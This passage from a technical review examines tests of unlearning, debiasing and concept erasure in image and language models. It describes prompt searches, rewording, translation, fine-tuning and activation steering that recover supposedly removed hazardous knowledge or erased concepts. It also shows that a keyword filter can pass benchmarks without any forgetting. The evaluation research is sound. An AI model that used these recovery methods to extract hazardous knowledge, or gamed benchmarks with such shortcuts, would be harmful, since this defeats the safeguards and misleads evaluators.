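To lower the probability of a horse from 1 to $\varepsilon$, the edit must move the activations by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. If a share $\kappa$ of the region is also used for other concepts, their activations move too.

The second step needs a strong extra assumption. Donkeys may occupy much of the horse region, but donkey prompts are a tiny share of the prompts for everything else a model can draw, so the same share of all other prompts need not be affected. A shift in activations also need not visibly change the picture. The theorem therefore explains the direction of the trade-off better than its size.

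The measurements agree with that direction. STEREO kept 32.0% of neighbours for castles, whose estimated overlap is 0.27, and 1.8% for dogs, whose estimated overlap is 0.89. But the neighbours of "dog" include puppies and labradors, those of "cat" include kittens, and those of "horse" include mares and foals. A model that can no longer draw dogs shouldn't be able to draw labradors. Under SEE, the missing labrador would count as a success, while Wang and colleagues count it as damage. The overlap estimate has the same problem. For horses, mares alone bring it to 0.78, and all the other neighbours together add only 0.03.

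Some of the reported trade-off is therefore a matter of definition, but not all of it, because STEREO also degraded images of donkeys, and losing bananas would be an unwanted effect of erasing Pikachu. The result was weaker for the five additional targets, where the average share of neighbours kept fell only from 65.0% to 58.8% as overlap rose from 0.37 to 0.83. All ten targets are objects, so the study does not show how overlap affects styles, real people or unsafe content.

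A paper that reports only one of the two errors can make almost any method look good. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) provides a shared library that runs twelve methods through the same nine measurements. Its comparison found large trade-offs between erasing nudity and preserving image quality, which had been hard to see because the original papers used different evaluations.

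### Debiased models and neutral-looking prompts

*Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues, 2026, first released in December 2025) tested whether debiased models that generate balanced groups for a simple prompt, such as "a photo of a doctor", still do so when the prompt describes the person in more detail. It tested two debiased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 as well as ordinary models. One version used the method from *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (2023), which retrains the text encoder. The other used DiffLens, which adjusts the model's internal features during image generation.

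In their search, a language model writes a prompt word by word, with instructions not to mention gender or race. Small classifiers read the image model's activations and estimate the probability that the picture will show a chosen group $a$. The program looks for the prompt $s$ that maximises

$$\log P(s)+\lambda\log\Big(\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}P(a\,|\,s,\text{noise}_i)\Big)$$

The first term favours natural language, and the second favours prompts that produce images of the group over $K$ random starts. A larger $\lambda$ gives the second term more weight. The researchers generated 100 prompts for each condition, discarded those that revealed the group, and made ten images from each of the rest. The table shows the percentage of men.

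| Prompts | Ordinary model | Fine-tuned for fairness | DiffLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test prompts from the fine-tuning paper | 53 | 49 | 31 |
| New prompts from a language model | 69 | 59 | 44 |
| Language model told to hint at men | 85 | 73 | 46 |
| Search for prompts that produce men | 91 | 76 | 67 |

The fine-tuned model's balance held on prompts like those in the original paper. The ordinary model's 53% is also close to half, but only because prompts that mostly produce men and prompts that mostly produce women cancel out. Plitsis and colleagues attribute the fine-tuned model's 49% to real debiasing, and the fine-tuning paper's examples support this. In one, the gap between the shares of men and women for a single prompt fell from 0.95 to 0.10, though in another it fell only from 0.76 to 0.59.

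The balance weakened with new prompts, but some of the improvement remained. The row for the language model's ordinary prompts is the fairest guide to everyday use. In that row, the fine-tuned model was 9 points from an even split, compared with 19 for the ordinary model. The search results show that strongly skewed prompts exist, but not how often people write them. The search was also one-sided for the fine-tuned model, because prompts meant to produce women produced only 42% women.

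The classifier used four racial groups, so an even split would be 25% each. Fine-tuning had reduced the share of white people from 77% to 28% on the original test prompts. On new prompts from the language model, the share was 48%, compared with 76% for the ordinary model. The search added nothing here, since its prompts for white people reached only 40%. These results support the claim that the fine-tuned model is balanced on the original kind of prompt and somewhat improved on others, but not the claim that it is balanced in general.

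The experiment has two limitations. The classifiers that scored the images came from the fine-tuning paper, which may favour that method. Some of the published prompts are also not very neutral. One describes an engineer in a red dress, and another refers to a doctor and "her" patient, so a model that draws women for these prompts is partly doing what the text implies.

*ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in August 2026, but all were ordinary models, so it provides no evidence about mitigations. It used 1,656 prompts to generate 66,240 images of 92 occupations in related settings, in unrelated settings and with no setting. Changing the setting often left the gender unchanged. For example, dancers were women in at least 98% of images from every model, and carpenters were men in at least 97%. A replicator could test a debiasing method by running the same prompts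 on a debiased model and its original and comparing the results.

### When the prompt names a group

Debiasing can also go too far. DiffLens produced 69% women on the original test prompts. A debiased model can also overcorrect by drawing a woman when the user asks for a male doctor, which tests using only neutral prompts can't detect.

In *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether debiased versions of Stable Diffusion 2.1 still produce the gender a prompt specifies. They added "male" or "female" to prompts for 34 occupations. For each debiasing method, they took the five prompts whose images matched the text worst according to CLIP, generated 500 images and had three people count the images that showed the wrong gender.

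| Method | Correct gender when named (%) |
|---|---|
| No debiasing | 75.4 |
| Orth-Proj | 53.4 |
| Orth-Cali | 56.6 |
| SFID | 67.2 |
| Lian and colleagues' method | 74.6 |

Because there are two possible answers, 53.4% is close to what a model would score if it ignored the word. The figures are for the worst prompts rather than typical ones, which is also why the unedited model got a quarter of them wrong. Each method has its own five worst prompts, so the comparison isn't exact, but a drop of 22 points is too large to dismiss.

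An idealised case shows the cause. Let the embedding of "male doctor" be $d+mb$ and that of "female doctor" $d-mb$, where $b$ is the gender direction and $d$ has no component along it. Orth-Proj and Orth-Cali work by projection, and the projection formula given earlier turns both embeddings into $d$, so the image model receives the same input whichever one the user requested.

Lian and colleagues' method shrinks the gender component without removing it. By their formula, about 38% of the component remains when it is small, and slightly more when it is larger. "Male doctor" starts with a large component, so enough may remain to determine the gender shown in the picture, while the small component in "doctor" gets even smaller. Their claim that the method preserves groups named in the prompt holds in this test, where it produced only four more errors in 500 images than the unedited model. But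 they ran the test themselves, and nobody else has repeated it yet.

The gain in fairness was also limited. Averaged over all 34 neutral prompts, the imbalance score fell from 47.9 to 39.7. For two groups, that corresponds to a change from roughly 84:16 to 78:22. Orth-Proj scored almost the same on these prompts (39.6), despite a much larger loss of accuracy.

SFID, which had an intermediate result, replaces the embedding coordinates that best predict a group with neutral values. In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested SFID's assumptions on photographs of faces while developing a rival method. Of the 50 coordinates that best predicted gender in one photo collection, only 24 were among the best 50 in another. After SFID replaced 100 of the 512 coordinates, a simple classifier could still predict gender from the embedding with 94.0% accuracy, down from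 94.7%. These results cast doubt on SFID's account of where bias is stored, but they don't establish how well SFID debiases generated pictures, because the tests used image embeddings and Stable Diffusion uses text embeddings.

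## Testing language models with new prompts

Unlearning tests for language models often cover an even narrower range of prompts than erasure tests for image models. In TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, an unlearning method trains the model on the questions and answers in the forget set, and the evaluation reuses those questions, some of them slightly altered. A good score shows that the method worked on its training examples, but it is weak evidence that the method works when someone words the question differently, asks in another language or asks two things at once.

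### When forget and retain questions meet

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that unlearning benchmarks are weak measures of progress. They examined 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% used separate forget and retain questions. To pass such a test, a method only has to tell the two lists apart. They demonstrated this with a filter that searches the question and the model's answer for the full name of a forgotten author and, if it finds one, replaces the answer with a refusal. On TOFU's largest forget set, the filter refused 99.7% of the forget questions and let every retain answer through, while the model behind it had forgotten nothing. (It would not meet TOFU's stated goal of matching a retrained model.)

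ECO, a published method, accidentally relied on a similar shortcut. It trains a classifier to recognise forget questions and then corrupts their embeddings. On WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge, the test software put a line naming the subject before each question, and the retain subjects had names such as "college biology". The classifier learned to rely on the word "college". When Thaker and colleagues removed the line, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

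They also changed the questions in ways that an ordinary user might. For TOFU, they joined a question about a forgotten author to one about a retained author. A model retrained without the forgotten author makes up an answer about that author and answers correctly about the other. In their example, a model unlearned with preference optimization refused both questions, while ECO answered both correctly, revealing information about the forgotten author. Both methods scored clearly lower on retain questions when these were joined to forget questions. Gradient ascent's score hardly changed, but it was lower to begin with.

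One test on WMDP replaced a wrong option in harmless retain questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the forget data. The unedited model generally did better than before, presumably because the odd option is easy to rule out, but the accuracy of the model edited with RMU fell by about 28 points across all subjects, nearly to the level of guessing. One virus name among the options is apparently enough to trigger the meaningless activation that RMU attaches to the forgotten subject.

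Except for ECO's answer, these results concern damage to knowledge the model should have kept. They also matter for testing whether it has forgotten what it should, because a method that reacts to names and keywords may not react to a question that avoids them.

### Rephrasing questions about hazardous knowledge

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, used new prompts to test two unlearning methods, RMU and LLMU. LLMU is a form of gradient ascent with an extra term that holds the model's predictions on other text steady. They made Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B unlearn either WMDP's subjects or all the biology in Wikipedia. They then reworded the test questions, translated them, or added solved questions from other subjects to the prompts. They report increases in accuracy of up to 1,750%, but that largest increase was from 1.0% to 17.8%, which is still below the 25% expected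 from guessing.

Accuracy can fall below chance because the unlearned models often write something other than A, B, C or D. The paper also gives the accuracy on only the questions where the model chose a letter. Dividing the overall accuracy by this figure gives the share of questions the model answered with a letter. Each pair in the table shows the result for the plain question first and for the most effective prompt change second.

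| Edited model and subject | Accuracy before unlearning | Accuracy after unlearning | Share answered | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LLMU, WMDP cyber-security | 46.6% | 1.0% → 17.8% | 2% → 38% | 51.4% → 46.8% |
| Llama, LLMU, WMDP biology | 71.0% | 3.0% → 37.4% | 5% → 77% | 59.4% → 48.6% |
| Llama, LLMU, Wikipedia biology | 69.6% | 11.7% → 39.6% | 20% → 62% | 57.2% → 64.3% |
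| Llama, RMU, Wikipedia biology | 69.6% | 13.6% → 37.6% | 40% → 89% | 34.2% → 42.4% |
| Zephyr, RMU, WMDP biology | 66.3% | 14.6% → 27.4% | 37% → 78% | 39.1% → 35.0% |

Most of the headline increase comes from the models answering more often. When the LLMU models do answer, they are right about half the time or more, and on cyber-security they are right as often as the original model. LLMU had mostly stopped the model from answering, without removing much of its knowledge. RMU did better on WMDP. Zephyr's 35.0% is not far above guessing, and no prompt change raised Llama's accuracy to a useful level. These figures probably overstate recovery a little, because they take the best of many prompt changes and because the models may have answered mainly the easier questions.

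Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, handled missing answers better. They scored each unreadable output at 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing, and separately checked which of the four letters had the highest probability, regardless of what the model wrote. They used similar kinds of prompt changes to test eight unlearning methods on WMDP's biology questions, with models from the Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3 families.

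Models treated with RMU and two other methods stayed close to their low starting scores and kept their general knowledge. TAR, which aims to make a model resist later tampering, and three more methods also held up, but models treated with these four lost general knowledge, so part of the resistance may be due to general damage. ELM, which trains a model to answer like a novice, failed. Accuracy after ELM was around 30%, but it rose to 57.3% when unrelated filler text in another language came before the question. The unedited model scored 66.5%, so the filler text brought the model back to 78% of its original accuracy above the level of guessing. ELM models also gave more correct free answers than RMU models in the test by Fan and colleagues described earlier, so two quite different measurements suggest that ELM is weak.

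The claim that RMU resists recovery held up in two independent prompt tests on WMDP, though not perfectly. The RMU model chose an answer letter on only 40% of the questions, and about 40% of those choices were correct. Jang, Hossain and colleagues conclude that answer formats explain many of the recoveries reported earlier. The table supports this for RMU on WMDP but not for LLMU, which they did not test.

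### Adversarial questions about invented authors

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues reached a much bleaker conclusion in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (August 2026). They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU and applied NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, a variant of NPO that also rewards plausible alternative answers. They used the smallest forget set, which has 40 questions about two authors. A second language model wrote eight types of adversarial prompt, such as role play, appeals to authority and hypothetical questions, and revised the ones that failed. A judge model scored how much of the correct answer each response revealed, from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack.

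The success rate was 72.8% for NPO, 74.7% for SimNPO, 75.3% for AltPO and 84.3% for RMU. It was 87.5% for what the paper calls the unprotected base model, presumably the model before unlearning. The four methods had scored well on TOFU's measure, forget quality, with p-values between 0.765 and 0.999.

The success rates are hard to interpret because the researchers did not run the same test on a model that had never been trained on information about the authors, which could guess some of the answers. The paper's main example is a response saying that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which his surname suggests. The judge also accepts wrong answers. One of the researchers checked ten responses by hand and disagreed with the judge on three. The judge had counted seven of the ten as leaks, but two of those seven were false. In one, the model described an author's parents as an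 architect and a journalist instead of a florist and a game developer. The ten responses were not a random sample, so they can't be used to correct the rates.

Some recoveries are almost certainly real, however. The NPO model exactly reproduced a 27-word sentence about an author's parents, which a model retrained without the data on that author could not have done. This counts against the claim that NPO models behave like retrained ones, although the study doesn't show how often this happens.

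### Other languages and other wordings

Gupta and colleagues also translated the 40 questions into seven languages. Only 33 of 1,116 responses, about 3%, shared enough words with the correct answer to count as leaks, and none of these were in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. This count could be too low, because word overlap misses paraphrases, and a correct answer in Japanese would score zero against an English reference. They ran this test only on the four unlearned models, so it is unclear whether the model could answer in those languages before unlearning.

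Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, included the missing comparisons. They taught models from three families a set of facts in one language, made them unlearn the facts in that language, and measured the probability of the correct answer across 174 combinations of language and script. The share of the knowledge that remains is

$$R=\frac{p_{\text{unlearned}}-p_{\text{never trained}}}{p_{\text{before}}-p_{\text{never trained}}}$$

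so 0 matches a model that never saw the facts and 1 means that nothing has changed. The Llama models had little to lose in other languages. Training raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.76 in the training language, but by only 0.03 on average when both question and answer were in another language. The low leakage in the seven-language test may therefore partly reflect facts that were never available in those languages. (The average includes many languages in which the models are weak, so German or Spanish would probably do better.)

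The next table gives the share removed, $1-R$, when Skow and colleagues stopped each method at about the same degree of forgetting in the training language.

| Method | Same language | Question in another language | Question and answer in another language | Other languages with at least 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97.2% | 91.0% | 81.8% | 30.0% |
| GradDiff | 99.7% | 96.4% | 110.5% | 71.1% |
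| RMU | 100.2% | 91.1% | 63.5% | 18.0% |

Translating only the question exposes little of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. Changing the language of the answer as well exposes more, but the model knew little in that language to begin with, so even a large remaining share can be a small probability. GradDiff's 110.5% means that it again forgot more than a retrained model would. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) tested unlearning with TOFU in five languages in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* and found that forgetting transfers best between languages that share a script or a family.

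The script a question is written in can matter more than its language. In one of Skow and colleagues' examples, a model unlearned a fact from a Hindi question written in Latin letters, and the probability of the answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001. The probability fell only from 0.984 to 0.955 when the same question was written in the usual Hindi script. Changing the wording of an English prompt has a smaller effect. For one fact about an author's name, the answer still had a probability of 0.827 after a request beginning "Tell me" and 0.621 after a question beginning "What is".

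Testers who try many wordings of a prompt have to decide how to combine the scores. If one of ten paraphrases gets the model to reveal a secret, the average leak is 0.1 and the worst case is 1. For private data, the worst case is the relevant figure because an attacker needs only one answer. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) uses a language model to grade the answers to paraphrased questions. It argues that the worst case is too harsh for the retain set, where a paraphrase can lead the model to an equally valid wording of the answer.

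### Debiasing by instruction

*Debiasing should be Good and Bad* (Morabito, Kabbara and Emami, 2023) was an early test of whether reversing a debiasing prompt also reverses its effect. It examined Self-Debiasing, a 2021 method that has the model continue a text after a description such as "rude" and then lowers the probability of the words this description favours. With GPT-2, the method cut the average rate of toxic traits from 22.2% to 9.7%. If this effect depended on the meaning of the description, replacing "rude" with "polite" should have raised the rate above 22.2%. Instead, the rate fell to 13.0% with "polite" and to 15.8% with random letters, so much of the effect came from the mechanism, whatever the description. Reversing a plain instruction to GPT-3 did reverse its effect. Telling the model to be polite lowered the rate from 11.9% to 7.2%, and the opposite instruction raised it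 to 32.6%. These models are long out of date, but a meaningless prompt is still useful as a control when testing debiasing prompts.

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, used such controls in a larger study of four models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Falcon families. Their test sentences mention two occupations and a pronoun, and the model must choose which person the pronoun refers to. For each of 40 occupations, they took the rate at which the model chose that occupation when the pronoun was male and subtracted the rate when it was female. They defined the model's bias as the average size of these differences. To measure how far bias transfers, they correlated the 40 differences from the model's next-token probabilities with those from its prompted answers. Without debiasing, the correlation was at least 0.94 for every model.

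On Llama 3 8B, a fairness instruction lowered the bias only from 27.8% to 25.8%. Asking the model to explain stereotypes or revise its answer raised it slightly, to between 29.0% and 29.6%. This technique is also called self-debiasing but is unrelated to the 2021 method of that name. Two strategies had large effects. First replacing the sensitive words with neutral placeholders reduced the bias to 5.7% and the correlation to 0.69. Stating the opposite of common stereotypes before the question reduced the bias to 9.3% or 18.1%, depending on the wording, while neutral statements of the same kind left it at about 28.9%.

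Neither strategy worked on every model. With placeholders, the correlation stayed between 0.88 and 0.95 on the other three models. The reversed stereotypes made it negative on three models but left it at 0.87 on Falcon. As Sivakumar and colleagues conclude, no prompt-based strategy consistently broke the transfer of bias. But correlation doesn't measure the size of the bias, so a prompt that halved every occupation's bias would leave the correlation at 1, and Llama 3 70B's correlation of −0.80 means that the model had largely reversed the stereotypes. The paper's main results table gives Llama 3 8B and Mistral identical figures in all eight columns for plain prompting, presumably through a copying error, so Mistral's baseline is uncertain.

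### One question in three forms

BBQ, a widely used benchmark of stereotypes, includes questions that the text doesn't give enough information to answer. Xu, He and colleagues (2025), in *BiasFreeBench*, quote one about an office shared by someone who jogs after work and someone who uses a wheelchair. The question is who is productive, and the right response is that one can't tell. Suppose a tester puts three versions to a model 100 times each and gets these invented counts:

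| Version | Stereotyped answer | Stereotyped | Opposite | Can't tell | Bias-Free Score | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: "Who is productive?" | The jogger | 5 | 15 | 80 | 95% | −10 |
| Paraphrased: "Who gets a lot done?" | The jogger | 20 | 10 | 70 | 80% | +10 |
| Reframed: "Who is unproductive?" | The wheelchair user | 30 | 0 | 70 | 70% | +30 |

Xu and colleagues introduced the Bias-Free Score, which is the share of answers that are not stereotyped. The bias score is the number of stereotyped answers minus the number of opposite ones, per 100 questions. On the original question alone, the model would appear to lean slightly against the stereotype. In the reframed version, the stereotyped answer is the other person, so a tester who forgot to change the scoring key would record a Bias-Free Score of 100% for that version instead of 70%.

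Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, call the gap between the two framings the *framing disparity*:

$$FD=\text{Bias}(\text{positive framing})-\text{Bias}(\text{negative framing})$$

In the example it is $-10-30=-40$, although the average bias over the two framings is only +10. Real models can behave like this. Llama-3.2-3B scored −13.3 on BBQ's positively framed questions about disability and +28.1 on the negatively framed ones. (A replicator should not copy the paper's printed formula for the bias score, $(1-\text{accuracy})\,(2n_{\text{stereotyped}}/n-1)$, where $n$ counts all prompts. It would give the reframed question −12. Counting only the answers that name a person in the second bracket gives the correct +30.)

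Across eight models, bias on BBQ was on average about twice as large under negative framing as under positive framing. On a benchmark of harmful requests, positively framed prompts drew more harmful responses, so testers can't pick the harder framing in advance. Earlier debiasing prompts reduced the bias and the framing gap on BBQ. On harmful requests, they reduced harmful responses on average but often left the framing gap in place, and on yes-or-no decisions about people they sometimes made results worse. Lim and colleagues propose a method in which the model considers the opposite framing before revising its answer. They report that in their own tests it cut the framing gap on BBQ by 92% but required four model calls per question.

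### Prompting and training compared

Xu and colleagues compared four prompting and four training techniques on seven models, though some training techniques could not be applied to every model. The table shows Bias-Free Scores on BBQ for some of them.

| Technique | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 81.2% | 44.3% | 50.3% |
| Asking the model to recheck its answer | 82.7% | 90.8% | 58.4% | 91.3% |
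| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | 82.8% | 92.6% | 87.2% | 92.0% |
| Training on unbiased answers | 52.1% | 81.2% | 44.4% | 40.3% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 58.6% | 85.9% | 43.4% | 45.9% |
| Task vector | 82.8% | 90.0% | 64.6% | 47.3% |

Prompting did better overall. The *task vector* method trains a copy of the model to be biased, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model. It looks competitive on Llama, but it lowered that model's accuracy by 23 points on a reading test and 34 points on a test of cause and effect.

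In these experiments, preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, generalised across bias types. It worked about as well with gender examples alone as with examples of all types, whereas training on unbiased answers worked best with the full mix. This is promising for developers who have examples of only one kind of bias, but preference training lowered the scores of both Qwen models in the table, and almost every variant of it made Qwen2.5 worse. On open-ended conversations, it improved all six models that received it.

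The large gains from prompting also call for some caution. Xu and colleagues offered the models only the two people as options, so choosing at random would score about 50%, which is roughly where most untreated models start. A prompt that makes a model decline to choose can therefore raise the score a great deal without changing what the model does when it has to choose. This may be why rechecking added 30 points for Llama-3.1-8B in this test, while a similar technique slightly increased bias in the pronoun test. *Self-Debias* (2026), which promotes its own training method, reports that Llama-3.1-8B lost 9.5 points on average when simply prompted to correct itself. The claim that a model can remove its own bias on request holds on BBQ, but it can't be assumed to hold elsewhere.

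### Why passing these tests is not enough

All the tests in this section change only the input, not the weights, so they can refute a claim that knowledge was removed but can't confirm it. With RMU, for example, a reworded question won't recover the facts if it still triggers the meaningless activation, even though the facts may remain in weights that RMU didn't change.

Llama edited with RMU passed every prompt test on WMDP that Doshi and Stickland tried. They then trained it briefly on general web text that wasn't selected for relevance to the unlearned subjects. Its accuracy rose from 10.8% to 72.0% on the biology questions (71.0% before unlearning) and from 6.0% to 46.8% on the cyber-security questions (46.6% before unlearning). Xiang and colleagues recovered 50% of the unlearned knowledge from a Qwen model and 90% from a Gemma model by changing the activations while the models ran, without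 changing the weights. A user who can only enter text can't use either method. Debiasing prompts are easier to bypass, because anyone who controls the full prompt can leave them out.

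## Testing whether an erased concept is still in an image model

When new prompts fail to bring back an erased concept, the concept may be gone from the weights, or it may still be there but unreachable through text. To find out which, testers also search for numerical inputs that nobody could type, have the model continue a half-finished picture, or change its activations while it generates an image. If the concept returns, they usually conclude that the model had kept it, but this is only valid if the test itself didn't introduce the concept.

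### Two accounts of what an edit does

Lu and colleagues distinguish two things that an edit might do to a concept such as churches. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model draws image $x$ for prompt $c$ satisfies

$$P(x\,|\,c)\propto P(x)\,P(c\,|\,x)$$

$P(x)$ is the probability that the model generates image $x$ without a prompt, and $P(c|x)$ measures how well the image fits prompt $c$. An edit can change $P(c|x)$ so that the word "church" no longer steers the model towards churches. The model is still just as likely to generate churches without the word. Lu and colleagues call this *guidance-based avoidance*. An edit can also lower $P(x)$ for all images of churches, which they call *destruction-based removal*. Only a fall in $P(x)$ is consistent with a claim that the concept was removed, and the fall may be partial. In the abstract of the final version, Lu and colleagues describe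 complete removal as a possible but not certain result of such an edit.

If an edit only steers the model away from a concept, other ways of producing it should still work. Lu and colleagues tested this in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using seven editing methods on ten objects and three artists' styles. They searched for an embedding, and for a string of word pieces, that would make the edited model produce the concept. They had the edited model finish an image that the unedited model had begun, or fill in a blank square in a picture of the concept. They also added extra noise after each denoising step, so that the image could leave the path along which the edit deflects it. The final version of the paper adds a test in which they train a small classifier to recognise the concept in half-finished images and use it to guide the edited model towards the concept.

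Lu and colleagues also varied the strength of the edit and looked at what the model generated in place of the erased concept. A model that has only lost its guidance should generate a mixture of things, as it does for an empty prompt. A model in which churches have become unlikely should consistently generate whatever is most similar to a church. Gradient ascent produced consistent substitutes, while ESD produced varied ones. This is weak evidence by itself because, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, an edit that only steers the model can also lead to one consistent substitute.

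The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on concepts that were not erased. The task vector method works as it does for debiasing, but with a copy of the model trained on the concept.

| Method | Named prompt | Learned embedding | Optimised prompt | Image begun by unedited model, 5 of 50 steps | Same, 10 steps | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
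|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

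All seven methods look successful when the prompt names the concept. On the other tests, gradient ascent, STEREO and the task vector method mostly did much better than the rest, but they also damaged unrelated concepts the most. The ranking varies by test. RECE resisted optimised prompts slightly better than the task vector method but did far worse on images that the unedited model had begun. STEREO's rate on such images rose from 3.2% to 21.2% when the unedited model ran ten steps instead of five. A paper that reports a single recovery test can therefore be misleading.

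The blank-square test is less informative than it looks because the classifier scored the whole picture, and the square covers only 19% of it. As a result, the classifier detected the concept in 61.7% to 69.1% of images, depending on the method, compared with 77.7% for the unedited model. CLIP scores for the square alone distinguish the methods better, ranging from 22.7 for STEREO to 26.9 for UCE, compared with 29.5 for the unedited model.

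In the noise test, Lu and colleagues generated 24 images per prompt and kept the one that CLIP rated closest to the concept, which raises the success rate. When another team later ran this test on 67 combinations of concept and method, the average success rate was 4% with one image and 39% with the best of 24. Some of the effect also appears without extra noise. With a standard sampler that adds a normal amount of noise, Lu and colleagues got rates of 13.0% for ESD-u, 16.9% for UCE and 20.4% for ESD-x, whereas a sampler without added noise gave rates near zero. They don't specify whether those figures also come from the best of several images. Their proof sketch that noise can bring back an erased concept assumes that a trace of the concept remains, so it can't show that one does.

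Lu and colleagues trained ESD for 200 steps, while the ESD paper used 1,000, so their ESD models may be weaker than the published ones. But two of ESD's developers co-wrote the study, so the team is unlikely to have chosen the setting to make ESD look bad.

### Prompts, embeddings and starting noise

In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of input to edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They erased ten everyday classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks, and used an object detector to count how often each class still appeared. Besides ESD and UCE, they tested Receler, which trains its add-on module against optimised prompts.

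| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt naming the class | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Optimised prompt | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Embedding learned on the unedited model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Embedding learned on the edited model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Starting noise computed with the unedited model, empty prompt | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Starting noise computed with the edited model, empty prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

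The unedited model drew the class for 96.1% of ordinary prompts, and the three methods reduced that to between 15% and 27%. These remaining cases still count against the suppression claims, because the prompts were as plain as "a photo of" followed by the class name. Lu and colleagues found much lower rates, 1% to 4%, but they tested other objects and used a classifier instead of a detector. A detector can find an airplane in the background of a picture that a classifier would label as something else.

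Receler's training protected it against optimised prompts, but not against embeddings that Weng and colleagues learned on the Receler model itself. The other rates depend on how the test is run. For example, when the team added slight noise to the reference images, the rate for embeddings learned on the unedited model rose from 41.2% to 74.0% for ESD and from 35.7% to 54.2% for UCE.

The last two rows need a different reading. To compute the starting noise, the researchers took a picture of an airplane and ran the generator backwards, which gives noise from which the model should redraw the picture. In the notation used earlier, one forward step of the generator is

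$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\tfrac{\alpha_{t-1}}{\alpha_t}}\,\big(x_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon\big)+\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the network's noise estimate. The backward step solves the same equation for $x_t$. If $\epsilon$ is the same in both directions, the two steps cancel exactly, whatever its value. A network that gave the same estimate for every input would have learned nothing about airplanes, yet it would return any picture of one unchanged. Real estimates differ a little from step to step, so the round trip is only approximate, but a rate above 90% is what one would expect even from a model that had forgotten the concept.

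Weng and colleagues write that such starting noise inherently preserves information about the concept, and the results of their proposed remedy support this. The remedy locates the target in the half-finished picture and overwrites that area with fresh noise. It lowered the rate in the last row from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE and from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler. Much of what came back had therefore been in the picture that the researchers supplied.

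The 95.2% for UCE is more revealing because its backward run used the unedited model. A good round trip therefore requires the edited model to make nearly the same estimates as the original when the prompt is empty. This agreement is expected, since UCE changes only how the network processes words, and it fits guidance-based avoidance.

### Changing activations while the model draws

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, introduced SAE-Audit, which changes the model's activations but not the prompt or the weights. They tested six erasure methods (ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE, MACE, SPEED and SDErasure) on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The 13 concepts were four objects, four painters' styles, four copyrighted characters or logos, and nudity. They used 20 prompts with ten random seeds each for each of the 78 combinations of method and concept, for a total of 15,600 units.

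Shi and colleagues first checked whether the erasure had worked under plain prompts. In 21% of units, the unedited model drew the concept cleanly and the edited model still drew it. Calculated from their counts, the rates were 11% for MACE, 13% for UCE, 15% for ESD-u, 19% for ESD-x, 25% for SDErasure and 40% for SPEED. These figures probably overstate the failures, because the threshold was low for at least some concepts. For cats, a detector score above about 0.003 counted as a failed erasure, but a later recovery had to reach 0.25 to count as a success. They then set aside 11 combinations, seven of them with SPEED, that had too few successful erasures to test further.

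For the other 67 they used *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. They trained these only on the unedited model. They then compared pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as a cat and a dog in the same street. Let $A$ be the difference in a feature's response between the two prompts in the unedited model, relative to how much that difference varies. Let $R$ be the share of the difference that remains after the edit. A high value of $A(1-R)$ picks out features that distinguished cats from dogs before the edit and hardly do so afterwards. Shi and colleagues combined 30 such features, with their values from the unedited model, into a fixed direction $v$ and added it to the edited model's activations $h$:

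$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

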